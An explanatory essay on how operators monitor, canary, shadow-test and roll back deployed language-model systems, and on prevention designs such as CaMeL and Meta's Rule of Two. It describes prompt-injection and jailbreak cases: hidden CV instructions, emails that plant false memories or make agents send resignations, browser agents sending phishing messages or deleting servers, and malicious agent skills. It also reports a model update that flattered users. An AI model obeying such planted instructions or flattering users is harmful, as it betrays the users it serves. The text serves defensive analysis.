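# Monitoring, shadow traffic and rollback in deployed language-model systems

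## Background: deployed language-model systems and the release practices they inherited

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as chatbots, which answer questions, and as agents, which also carry out tasks by operating other software. The organisation that runs such a system for users is its operator, whether or not it trained the model. Operators test their systems before release and add safeguards, which are any measures that prevent or limit harm, such as safety training, classifiers that block certain replies, limits on permissions and account bans. Some faults and attacks still get through. A fault or successful attack that remains possible after all testing before release is called a residual failure.

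Many operators plan for failures that prevention misses. They try new versions on copies of real traffic, watch the live system for trouble, and stay ready to patch it or return to an earlier version. Engineers who ran websites developed these practices before chatbots existed, for software whose failures are mostly easy to see. People disagree about how well the practices work for systems that write text and take actions, and some argue that operators should rely on preventing failures instead.

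### What a user reaches

A chatbot combines several pieces of software. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. The operator starts each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. Classifiers, which sort text into categories, may screen the user's question or the model's reply. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send an email, and memory carries details from earlier conversations into new ones. Routing software picks the model and the server for each request. Serving code runs the model and turns its numerical output into words.

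Because of routing, two people who ask the same question in the same product may get answers from different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. One name can also refer to two models. OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT in August 2026, but its programming tool Codex kept the July versions under the same names (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026).

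Each part can change or fail while the others stay the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes, none of them a change to the weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It had also shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The third cause was a line added to the system prompt to cap the length of replies, and one evaluation later showed that this line reduced performance by 3%. Anthropic's API, through which outside developers call the same models, was unaffected.

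Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes failures in the company's routing and serving code in the summer of 2025. In August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A separate server misconfiguration put stray Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

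Testing one part of a deployed system gives only partial information about the product. OpenAI runs its published safety evaluations on the model without the surrounding safeguards. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI relies on a block outside the model to keep graphic material from users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists more safeguards for the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more when an account is flagged as high-risk, and it runs monitors over all external use in which the model works with tools. A monitor is a classifier, model or person that examines live or logged activity for signs of harm.

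### Attacks and faulty releases

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its operator meant it to refuse. Suppose a school offers a homework assistant instructed to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil, who is both the user and the attacker, asks for a short story in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud, and the assistant writes out every answer.

In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The article attributes this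 weakness to how language models work. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives one stream of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence.

People use "prompt injection" in different senses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes some attacks by the user and calls attacks through hidden text "indirect". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying prompt injection when they mean jailbreaking. The narrower sense, which covers only hidden-text attacks, is more useful here because it separates users who misuse a system from users whom a stranger harms through it. For both kinds of attack, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim.

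In a faulty release, the operator's own change makes the system worse, and it stays worse until somebody changes it again. Rollback, which means returning a live system to an earlier version of its model, prompt, safeguard or code, suits this case well because the earlier version worked. It helps against an attack only if a recent change introduced the vulnerability; otherwise the operator has to release a new fix.

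Even so, the two problems require much the same resources: logs, monitors, staff on duty and a quick way to change the live system. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) argues for having monitors as well as safety training, partly because engineers can update a monitor rapidly when they discover a new attack. For its Atlas browser, OpenAI describes a rapid response cycle of finding attacks internally and shipping mitigations, which is close to how a web company handles bugs.

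### Practices from web software

Google calls the work of keeping large online services running site reliability engineering, and its books are the standard account of it. They start from the position that some failure is acceptable. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook for engineers, says that 100% "is never the right target for reliability". A team sets a lower target and treats the permitted shortfall as an error budget, which it can use to release changes. Releases use much of this budget because most incidents at Google begin with a push of new code or a new configuration.

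A canary release, named after the caged birds that miners carried to warn of gas, gives a new version to a small share of users first and compares the results with the old version. Google justifies the practice on the grounds that test environments never match live service exactly, so some defects will reach users whatever the team does beforehand. In its example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. Releasing that version to only 5% of traffic limits the overall error rate to 1% (0.20 × 0.05).

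The same arithmetic makes a canary's results hard to interpret, because an overall error rate of 1% may look like ordinary noise. Engineers must therefore count errors separately for each version. Google also advises against comparing the whole service before and after a change, because traffic varies over time. Weekend users, for example, behave differently from weekday users. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate from the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents.

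Google's budget model covers availability, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. Failed page loads can be added together, and users can retry them. But if a new version leaks one person's bank records, having kept it from 95% of users does not make up for the leak.

In shadow deployment, the operator runs a new model or safeguard on copies of live requests while users receive only the existing system's output, so unlike a canary release, it exposes no users to the change. Web engineers call this mirrored traffic or, at Google, "teeing". The copied requests are realistic, but the two systems can interfere with each other. If they share a cache, a store of recent results, each request reaches it twice and the cache looks more effective than it is. In a related method, deployment simulation, the operator replays stored conversations up to a user's message and has an unreleased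 model write the next reply.

Two further devices make a change easy to undo. A feature flag is a configuration switch that turns one function on or off without new code. *Google SRE工作手册* (Beyer, Murphy et al., 2020), the Chinese edition of Google's workbook, recommends flags because the parts of a service change at different speeds and because a team can disable one faulty feature while leaving the rest of a release in place. The other device is a complete second copy of the system, which requires twice the machinery. Engineers install the new version on the idle copy and redirect traffic to it. To roll back, they return traffic to the old copy.

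When something goes wrong, an alert reaches the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond at any hour. Incident response is the planned process of confirming, containing, repairing, disclosing and learning from a failure. Operators measure it by time to detect, which runs from the start of the failure until the operator knows of it, and time to mitigate, which runs from then until the failure stops causing new harm. Afterwards the team writes a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends deciding in advance which events require one, including any rollback by an on-call engineer and any failure of monitoring. The postmortem must be blameless, meaning that it identifies contributing causes without indicting a person or a team. Language-model operators have adopted this practice. Anthropic's public status page *Model output quality* (2025) tracked that summer's faults through the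 usual stages of investigating, monitoring and resolved, and ended with a link to a postmortem.

### Why language models are harder to release

The service in Google's example returns an error code when it fails, but a chatbot usually returns the same success code whether its answer is right or wrong, so the clearest signal in web operations is missing. In August 2025, faults affecting Claude passed Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so evaluations can miss the damage. Users began complaining early in the month, but the company could not at first tell their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only towards the end of August.

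The same question can also get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the serving code draws one at random. Some faults are intermittent too. One of Anthropic's was in a compiler, and it appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations and whether debugging tools were on. If an engineer repeats a user's failed request and gets a good reply, that is therefore only weak evidence that the system has no fault.

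Testing a language model also requires deciding what counts as correct. OpenAI's staff talk to each new model before launch in what they call "vibe checks", and OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that these involve judgement and taste. In April 2025 some testers felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it, found that it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and withdrew it within days. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases them.

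Finally, nobody can list in advance all the inputs a language model will receive. Google's rule is that a canary needs less traffic the more alike the requests are, and chatbot requests vary widely. They also change over time. OpenAI noted after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year before. Testing with simulated users helps, but the results can differ from live ones. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for the August GPT-5.6 Sol, while a live experiment showed no increase in bad replies. The simulations are deliberately harsh, which may explain the difference. The live experiment may also have been too small to catch a rare failure. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring after launch.

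### One imaginary update

The steps below follow the order that OpenAI described in 2025, with a shadow run added. The operator and all the numbers are invented.

An operator whose assistant handles ten million conversations a day has trained a new version to answer more briefly. The new version has a fault the operator doesn't know about, which affects one conversation in 10,000. In long conversations, it sometimes stops following a condition that the user set near the start, so a person who mentioned a nut allergy an hour ago gets a dinner plan with almonds in it.

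In offline tests, the team runs the new version on stored questions, with no users involved. It matches the old version in mathematics and coding and refuses the requests it should refuse. Staff chat with it and like it. Almost all of these exchanges are short.

In the shadow run, the new version receives copies of live requests for three days, and its replies go to a log. Graders compare 5,000 of these with the old version's replies and find the new replies shorter and equally accurate. A fault this rare will more often than not be absent from a sample of that size.

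The canary release starts at nine on Monday morning, when 2% of users get the new version. Over two days they have 400,000 conversations, and about 40 go wrong. One of the operator's monitors flags replies that contradict something the user said earlier. Its flag rate, the share of all traffic it marks as suspect, is normally 0.2%, which would give 800 flags. Even if it catches every new failure, the count rises only to 840, and chance alone moves such a count by about 28 in either direction. Meanwhile, users' ratings go up because people like the new version's shorter answers.

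**Full release.** On Wednesday the operator extends the new version to everyone, finishing at six in the evening.

Thursday is the first full day, and the monitor flags 21,000 conversations instead of the usual 20,000. Chance would now explain a difference of only about 140. The alert, which runs on daily totals, reaches the on-call engineer at nine on Friday morning. About twenty users have also complained, and the engineer can see from their examples what the extra flagged conversations have in common. The failure began with the first canary users, so the time to detect is four days.

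By eleven the engineer has added a line to the system prompt telling the model to restate the user's conditions before answering, which removes some of the failures. The team then rolls traffic back to the old version in stages, to avoid overloading its servers, and finishes at nine in the evening. The time to mitigate is twelve hours. Roughly 2,000 conversations have gone wrong since Monday.

The operator notifies the users it can identify, since some of them may still have the dinner plan. In the postmortem, the team finds that its offline tests contained almost no long conversations. It adds several thousand, arranges to count long conversations separately in the next canary, and sends the new version back to the first step.

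## The case for planning on successful attacks

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes the company's work to protect Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types for the user. It compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had a commercial reason to say the opposite, although the admission also lowers the standard customers will hold it to.

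OpenAI's reasoning starts with how much an agent reads and can do. Atlas may encounter hostile text in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any page on the web. It can also do much of what its user can do in a browser, so an attacker who takes control of it could send the user's mail or spend the user's money. In one demonstration, OpenAI's automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI says the nature of the problem makes it hard to offer guarantees, so it relies on responding rapidly to make each new attack take more effort than the last.

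Two weeks earlier, David C had made much the same prediction for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in a signed blog post rather than formal guidance. The post describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf. David C argues that engineers cannot fix this problem in language models as they can in ordinary software. He advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk and to make attacks less likely and less damaging.

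Most of that advice is about limiting what the system can do, which the post puts ahead of monitoring. The post adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. It is good support for the claim that attacks will succeed, but weaker support for relying on detection and repair afterwards.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole family after seeing a few examples, rather than rely on a fixed defence to resist every jailbreak. In their tests, even one example of each jailbreak method helped a great deal.

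Peng and colleagues also set out the conditions for this approach to work. The operator must learn of a new jailbreak before malicious users exploit it, and must be able to update the system fast. Each failure must do little enough harm that the operator can tolerate a few. They suggest paying people who report jailbreaks. They expect monitoring to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use much the same methods as malicious users. It would also help if people tried a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before trying it on something dangerous.

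### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Databases provide an example of a complete fix. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type a command of their own and copy or change the whole database. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the site sends the command with a blank for the visitor's text, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a value. The database never runs that text as a command, whatever the visitor types, so the defence works without anyone having to recognise an attack.

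A language model has no such blank. An operator can mark where an email begins and ends, and train the model to ignore instructions between the markers. But the markers are tokens too, and the model processes them together with the email in one calculation. Training gives the model a strong tendency to treat the email as material to read rather than orders to follow, but an attacker can look for wording that the model will obey anyway. David C is most doubtful about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

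Even a model that could label every sentence correctly would still have trouble, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads. An assistant asked to pay the invoices in a user's inbox, for example, has to take the amounts and account numbers from the emails. A forged invoice that looks real contains no stray command for the model to ignore, and a human clerk might pay it too, so OpenAI's comparison with scams fits this case closely.

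Jailbreaks have a different cause. The user is entitled to give the model instructions, so the model has to distinguish requests it should refuse from the rest. The pupil who wanted homework answers asked for a story, and there are countless other ways to ask. Defence against both attacks depends on judging language that the attacker chooses.

People who accept all this can still reject OpenAI's conclusion and treat the fact that attacks will succeed as a reason to hold the product back. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, says that hunting for attacks catches obvious failures but doesn't change "the underlying dynamic". He doubts that AI browsers are worth the risk to ordinary users until there are much clearer limits on what the browsers may do and whose instructions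 they should follow.

### How defences fare against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a new defence on attacks that already exist. A real attacker comes later, can study the defence, and needs to find only one way through it. A high score against old attacks may therefore be weak evidence of how well the defence will work once attackers try to break it.

Peng and colleagues cite representation rerouting, which alters a model's internal processing to stop it from producing harmful output. It made models substantially more robust, but people publicly broke it within hours of its release. Peng and colleagues also cite computer vision, where researchers have tried to stop small changes to a picture from fooling image classifiers. Existing attacks often defeated new defences once they were properly tuned. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, whom they quote, describes the result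 of a decade of work and thousands of papers as "limited progress".

Given this record, it is unwise to release a product on the assumption that its newest safeguard will hold. The record cannot prove that a lasting defence is impossible, and it makes defences look worse than they are in practice. Researchers count a defence as broken when one skilled person defeats it, while an operator also cares how many people can. A safeguard that takes an expert hours to defeat may stop nearly everyone else.

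### The attacks of July and August 2026

The past summer's research concentrated on agents, and several teams attacked products that people already use.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personal agents that read a user's email and keep notes about the user between sessions. They sent each agent a single email meant to plant a false memory. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the memory, did not reveal this in its visible reply, and acted differently in a later session because of the memory. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) against the agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's tools and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also remained effective against defences that screened the input, changed the model or constrained the system around it.

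These were test mailboxes, so the percentages measure how well the attack works, not how common it is. But they are far above the 1% or so that makes an attack seem rare. The attack's design also creates two problems for a monitor. First, the damage may come weeks after the email, when nobody connects the two. Second, David C's post recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack by trial and error, but Zhang and colleagues did this on their own stand-in agent. The target received only one email, so the operator would have had no earlier failures to notice.

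At the Black Hat security conference in August, the company Zenity presented attacks on five browsers with built-in agents: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft's Edge with Copilot. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes what the agents did after reading ordinary-looking content with hidden instructions. Atlas sent phishing messages from the victim's own WhatsApp account. Gemini deleted live servers belonging to the victim. Comet gave the attacker control of the victim's computer. One attack took over several accounts through Claude, even in the mode that asks the user before acting.

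Zenity sells security for agents and has an interest in alarming results. It also gives no success rates, so its demonstrations show that each attack can work, but not how reliably. Its account of one disclosure is more informative. Perplexity responded to a report by adding a fixed rule outside the model to block its agent's access to files on the user's computer. Zenity got round the rule, and later did so again. In a summary of the conference, Zenity (2026) says that some companies patched quickly while others regarded the behaviour as intended.

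Some of the summer's attacks exploited ordinary software around the model. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's tool for building workplace agents. If an employee clicked a malicious link, the tool would create an agent that followed the attacker's instructions. The agent would have the employee's access to email and files, and approval requests would be switched off. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June. OpenAI replied within a day and fixed it within four days by removing the link feature that made the attack possible.

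This rapid response worked well, partly because the flaw had a cause that could be removed, which prompt injection in general does not. The four days are counted from Zenity's report, but customers had been exposed for some time before that. A fair measure of time to detect would have to include any earlier, unreported use of the flaw.

Another flaw in surrounding software lasted longer. Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could start tasks in Claude for Chrome without the user's involvement. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, the nine available tasks included reading the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had reduced what an attacker could do by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports Manifold's finding that the remaining gap was still open eight versions later. The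 attacker needs a rogue extension in the victim's browser, and under the default setting the user still has to approve the task.

#### Attacks by criminals

All of these findings came from researchers. There is less evidence on criminals, but it includes at least one real campaign. Agents can install skills, which are small packages of instructions and code for particular jobs, from public collections. Zenity found that criminals had copied legitimate skills, let the copies build up a clean record, and then added instructions to steal passwords and other credentials. Vercel and GitHub, which hosted the skills, removed them within hours of learning about them. By then people had installed that family of skills more than a million times. This figure covers the whole family and includes installations from before the instructions changed, so it is not a count of victims.

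In a broader survey, the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills for AI agents in public collections and found thousands that were malicious and tens of thousands that were suspicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). Even ten thousand malicious skills would be only about 1% of the total, but anyone who publishes a skill can reach every agent whose user installs it.

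Criminals have also begun to sell prompt injection as a service. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools sold on closed forums, from about $150 a month, that write hidden instructions into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Tarre (2026) reported the research at the end of July in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. Proofpoint regards the tools as experimental and doubts that an agent would read the hidden text in one of the samples. It had not seen criminals use injection by email regularly or on a large scale, and notes that most reports of such attacks still come from researchers. It guesses that criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still makes money.

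The evidence on whether attacks can succeed is much stronger than the evidence on how many people are attempting them. An operator needs both kinds of evidence to estimate its losses.

### What scale does to a small success rate

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator's safeguards stop 99% of attacks, so the attack success rate is 1%. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the operator cuts the attack success rate to 0.1%, the attacker's chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%. But 1,000 attempts raise it back to about 63%, and making that many takes little effort when software writes them.

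Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that resists one email will probably resist a near copy of it, so 100 near copies are less likely to produce a success than 100 independent attempts. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

The operator cares about the total number of successful attacks across all attackers. Suppose its agents carry out 100 million tasks a day, and 10,000 of these involve an attack. At a 1% success rate, 100 attacks succeed every day. That is one task in a million, a failure rate a web company might consider excellent, but it adds up to 36,500 successful attacks a year.

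To expect less than one successful attack a year through prevention alone, the operator would need to keep the success rate below one in 3.65 million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 11 million test attacks with no successes. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those tested, and attackers can invent others.

The 10,000 is the least certain number in this example. If Proofpoint is right that most criminals are still focused on deceiving people, an operator might face 100 attacks a day, one of which succeeds. It could face far more attacks once somebody sells a tool that works.

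### Response time and harm

If some attacks are going to succeed, the operator can still limit how long each method goes on working. A simple model of the harm from one method of attack is:

**expected harm = successes per day × harm per success × (time to detect + time to mitigate)**

with both times measured in days. Take the operator with 100 successes a day, and suppose they all use the same method. If it needs 72 hours to notice the attack and stop it, the method succeeds 300 times. If it needs six hours, the method succeeds 25 times. To get down to 25 while still taking 72 hours, the operator would have to cut the success rate twelvefold, from 1% to about 0.08%.

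This equivalence is the best quantitative argument for planning on successful attacks. Safeguards have proved hard to improve and easy to get round, whereas an operator can respond faster by improving its logs, alerts and release tools and putting more staff on call. The model does not show that responding twelve times faster is cheaper than making the system twelve times safer, and the answer will differ between operators. An operator can also make both improvements, which would leave about two successful attacks instead of 300 because the terms multiply.

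The model also shows which part of the response to improve, because quick repairs help little when detection is slow. Suppose the 72 hours consist of 60 to detect the attack and 12 to stop it. An operator that could apply fixes instantly would still suffer 250 successful attacks. Similarly, in the imaginary case of the update that made the system forget a user's nut allergy, the operator took four days to notice the problem and twelve hours to fix it.

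The calculation assumes that a fix stops the attacks permanently. Perplexity's experience suggests that it often will not. Suppose attackers need 72 hours after each fix to find another method that works equally well. If the operator also takes 72 hours to respond, a working method exists half the time and attacks succeed 50 times a day on average. If the operator responds in six hours, a working method exists for six of every 78 hours, and the average falls to about eight successes a day. This is a six- to sevenfold reduction, compared with twelvefold in the earlier calculation. If attackers need only six hours to find a new method, cutting the response time from 72 hours to six reduces the average only from 92 successes a day to 50. A fast response therefore reduces successes by a much larger factor when each fix also blocks the obvious variations.

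Harm may also happen before an engineer has opened the alert, since an agent can delete a company's servers or send a password to an attacker in minutes. A quick fix then protects only later victims, and there may not be any. If all 300 successes come from emails that agents read within the first hour, an operator that responds in six hours prevents none of them. Faster response could even push attackers towards sudden, large campaigns, because they would want to finish before the fix. False memories may do nothing for weeks, which gives the operator longer to act, but blocking new emails does not remove the memories already in place.

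The hardest case for the model is a failure so bad that the operator cannot tolerate even one. Multiplying by the average harm per success treats a thousand small losses as equal to one enormous loss, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate where a single malicious output can directly cause substantial harm. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 is a catastrophe. An incident with 300 successes then has a 26% chance of including at least one catastrophe. A six-hour response that limits the incident to 25 successes lowers that chance to about 2.5%, but over 40 such incidents the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%.

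## The case for prevention: restricting what a system can do, or withholding it

People who favour prevention accept that a safeguard which stops 99% of attacks will fail against someone who keeps trying, so they conclude that nobody's safety should depend on such a safeguard. Some would restrict what the system can do, so that an attacker who fools the model gains little. Others would keep a system from the public until the evidence for its safety is good enough, because some harms are irreversible. Both groups can still use monitors and on-call engineers as a second line of defence.

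### Why a 99% defence fails

A failure rate of 1% is often tolerable when the failures are accidents. A delivery company that loses one parcel in 100 can predict its losses and insure against them, because nobody is causing them deliberately. But attackers study a defence, and once one of them finds a wording that gets through, they can reuse it or sell it. That wording may work close to 100% of the time until the operator notices.

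The alternative is a defence that works without anyone recognising the attack, as parameterised queries do for databases. It is usually a rule in ordinary software outside the model. If an agent's email tool accepts only addresses inside the company, an outsider can fool the model completely and the tool still won't send them anything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for businesses, says that a password or other valid credential may get an agent into a system but does not determine which actions the agent may take there, so security teams have to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

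A fixed rule applies no matter how persuasive a request is, but it protects only what it covers, and the engineers who write it can overlook a way around it. Perplexity used such a rule to block its agent's access to local files, and Zenity got around it twice.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL is a Google DeepMind design that tries to cover all of an agent's actions. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models and let only one of them read untrusted material.

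Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design and give a small example. A user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at three o'clock, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a team's message channel. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and none of the messages. It writes a plan in the form of a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the message.
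2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. Only the interpreter can use tools, and it fetches the messages.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns one value of the type requested, here an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label, called a capability, that records where the value came from and who may read it.
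5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a security policy. This is a short function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or denies the action.

A stranger might post a message in the channel telling any AI that reads it to forward the team's files. The message may deceive the quarantined model, but that model cannot forward anything or add a step to the program. The worst it can do is return a false address, which would send Bob's message to the stranger. Separating the two models does not prevent this, so CaMeL also needs labels and policies. A policy could block messages to any address that came from a place where strangers can write.

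The policies also show how prevention can make a system less useful. Nikolaou and colleagues give one that forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. If an assistant pays invoices from a user's inbox, this policy would block every payment, whether the invoice was forged or genuine. The user would have to type in the account numbers or keep a list of approved suppliers. No policy can ensure that the quarantined model's output is true. If the user only wants a summary of an email, whoever wrote the email may be able to distort the summary.

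### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with two other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks with tools such as email and calendars. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, while the attack success rate against SecureClaw was low but not zero. But CaMeL completed fewer tasks. Without attacks, it completed only 29 of 97 (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59 (61%). Under attack, CaMeL completed 195 of 629 tasks and SecureClaw completed 356.

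The SecureClaw team was testing its own system against CaMeL, a rival, and had to adapt CaMeL's published code, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed. All 629 attacks on CaMeL failed, but on its own that result shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 0.5%, and only for attacks like those in the benchmark. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because a hijacked quarantined model has no means of starting an action that the program does not contain.

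That guarantee is hardest to use with the most exposed agents, those that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally chooses each click after seeing the result of the last one, but CaMeL's planner has no access to the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got round this by having the planner generate instructions in advance for every foreseeable situation. These plans had 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that never ran. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the best models on a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and some small open models did up to 19% better this way.

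Foerster and colleagues then found an attack that the design does not stop. A plan for browsing the web will usually contain a branch for closing cookie notices. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can trick the agent into clicking through to the attacker's site, without adding any instruction to the plan. CaMeL's policies are little help, because "click here", unlike "send money", has no fixed meaning that a rule can refer to. Foerster and colleagues ran their agent without such policies and conclude that any defence against this kind of on-screen deception will be probabilistic. CaMeL therefore stops attacks that add instructions to a browser agent's plan, but protection against deceptive screens still depends on safeguards that sometimes fail.

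#### Successors in 2026

This year Nikolaou and colleagues extended the design with their own system, CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan before the agent does anything. In their example, a security team forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL checks each action when the agent reaches it, so it would detect a missing approval only at the last step, after the earlier ones had run. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every state the program can reach and searches for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends the path to the planner, which rewrites the plan. There is nothing to roll back when a plan fails this check, because none of it has run. However, the map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT can reject some safe plans.

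*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to groups of agents, in which an instruction hidden in one agent's database can spread to the others. It predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises the design, giving an example in which CaMeL fails to label a value because the program branch that would have triggered the label never runs. The leak is tiny, but it shows that even a design-based guarantee needs checking line by line. The paper also objects that building the two-model split into the architecture is rigid.

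### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks much less of a developer. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The reasoning is that the worst attacks need all three. In Meta's example, an attacker uses a spam email to tell an assistant to collect the contents of the user's inbox and send them back. The developer can stop this attack at any of the three points. The assistant might read email only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real inbox, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

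Meta describes three other cases. A travel assistant reads the web and has the user's details, so a person confirms each booking. The assistant also may not visit web addresses it has composed itself, since an address can leak private data. A research assistant can browse freely and fill in forms, but only in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A programming agent that changes live systems reads only material whose authors the company has vetted.

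Meta published the rule as a design principle without test results, so there is no attack success rate to compare with CaMeL's. The rule makes assistants less useful because it forbids one that many people would like, which reads strangers' emails, looks things up in the user's files and replies by itself. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by some other reliable check. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule fits badly with agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

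Memory is another difficulty, because the rule counts properties within a session. An agent could follow the rule in every session and still act on a false memory like those Zhang and colleagues planted, unless its developers also treat anything it remembers from untrusted material as untrusted.

### Withholding a system

Neither CaMeL nor the Rule of Two does much about jailbreaks, because both protect the user from third parties, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. To stop a user who wants help with a crime, operators mostly rely on safeguards that recognise bad requests, and attackers keep breaking safeguards of this kind. If the crime is serious enough, an operator can withhold the model.

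The argument for restricting or withholding a system starts from a limit of rapid response. Peng and colleagues, who proposed that approach, concede that the operator must be able to tolerate a few failures. A rollback limits how often a failure happens but does nothing about the first occurrence. Someone who has learned from a model how to break into a hospital's network still knows it after the operator restores the old version. On this view, releasing a system to find out whether it is dangerous is an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. The operator should have to produce evidence of safety beforehand, and a lack of evidence should count against release.

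#### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what users might do with it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic gave the model to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available and needed better safeguards before it could offer similar models widely.

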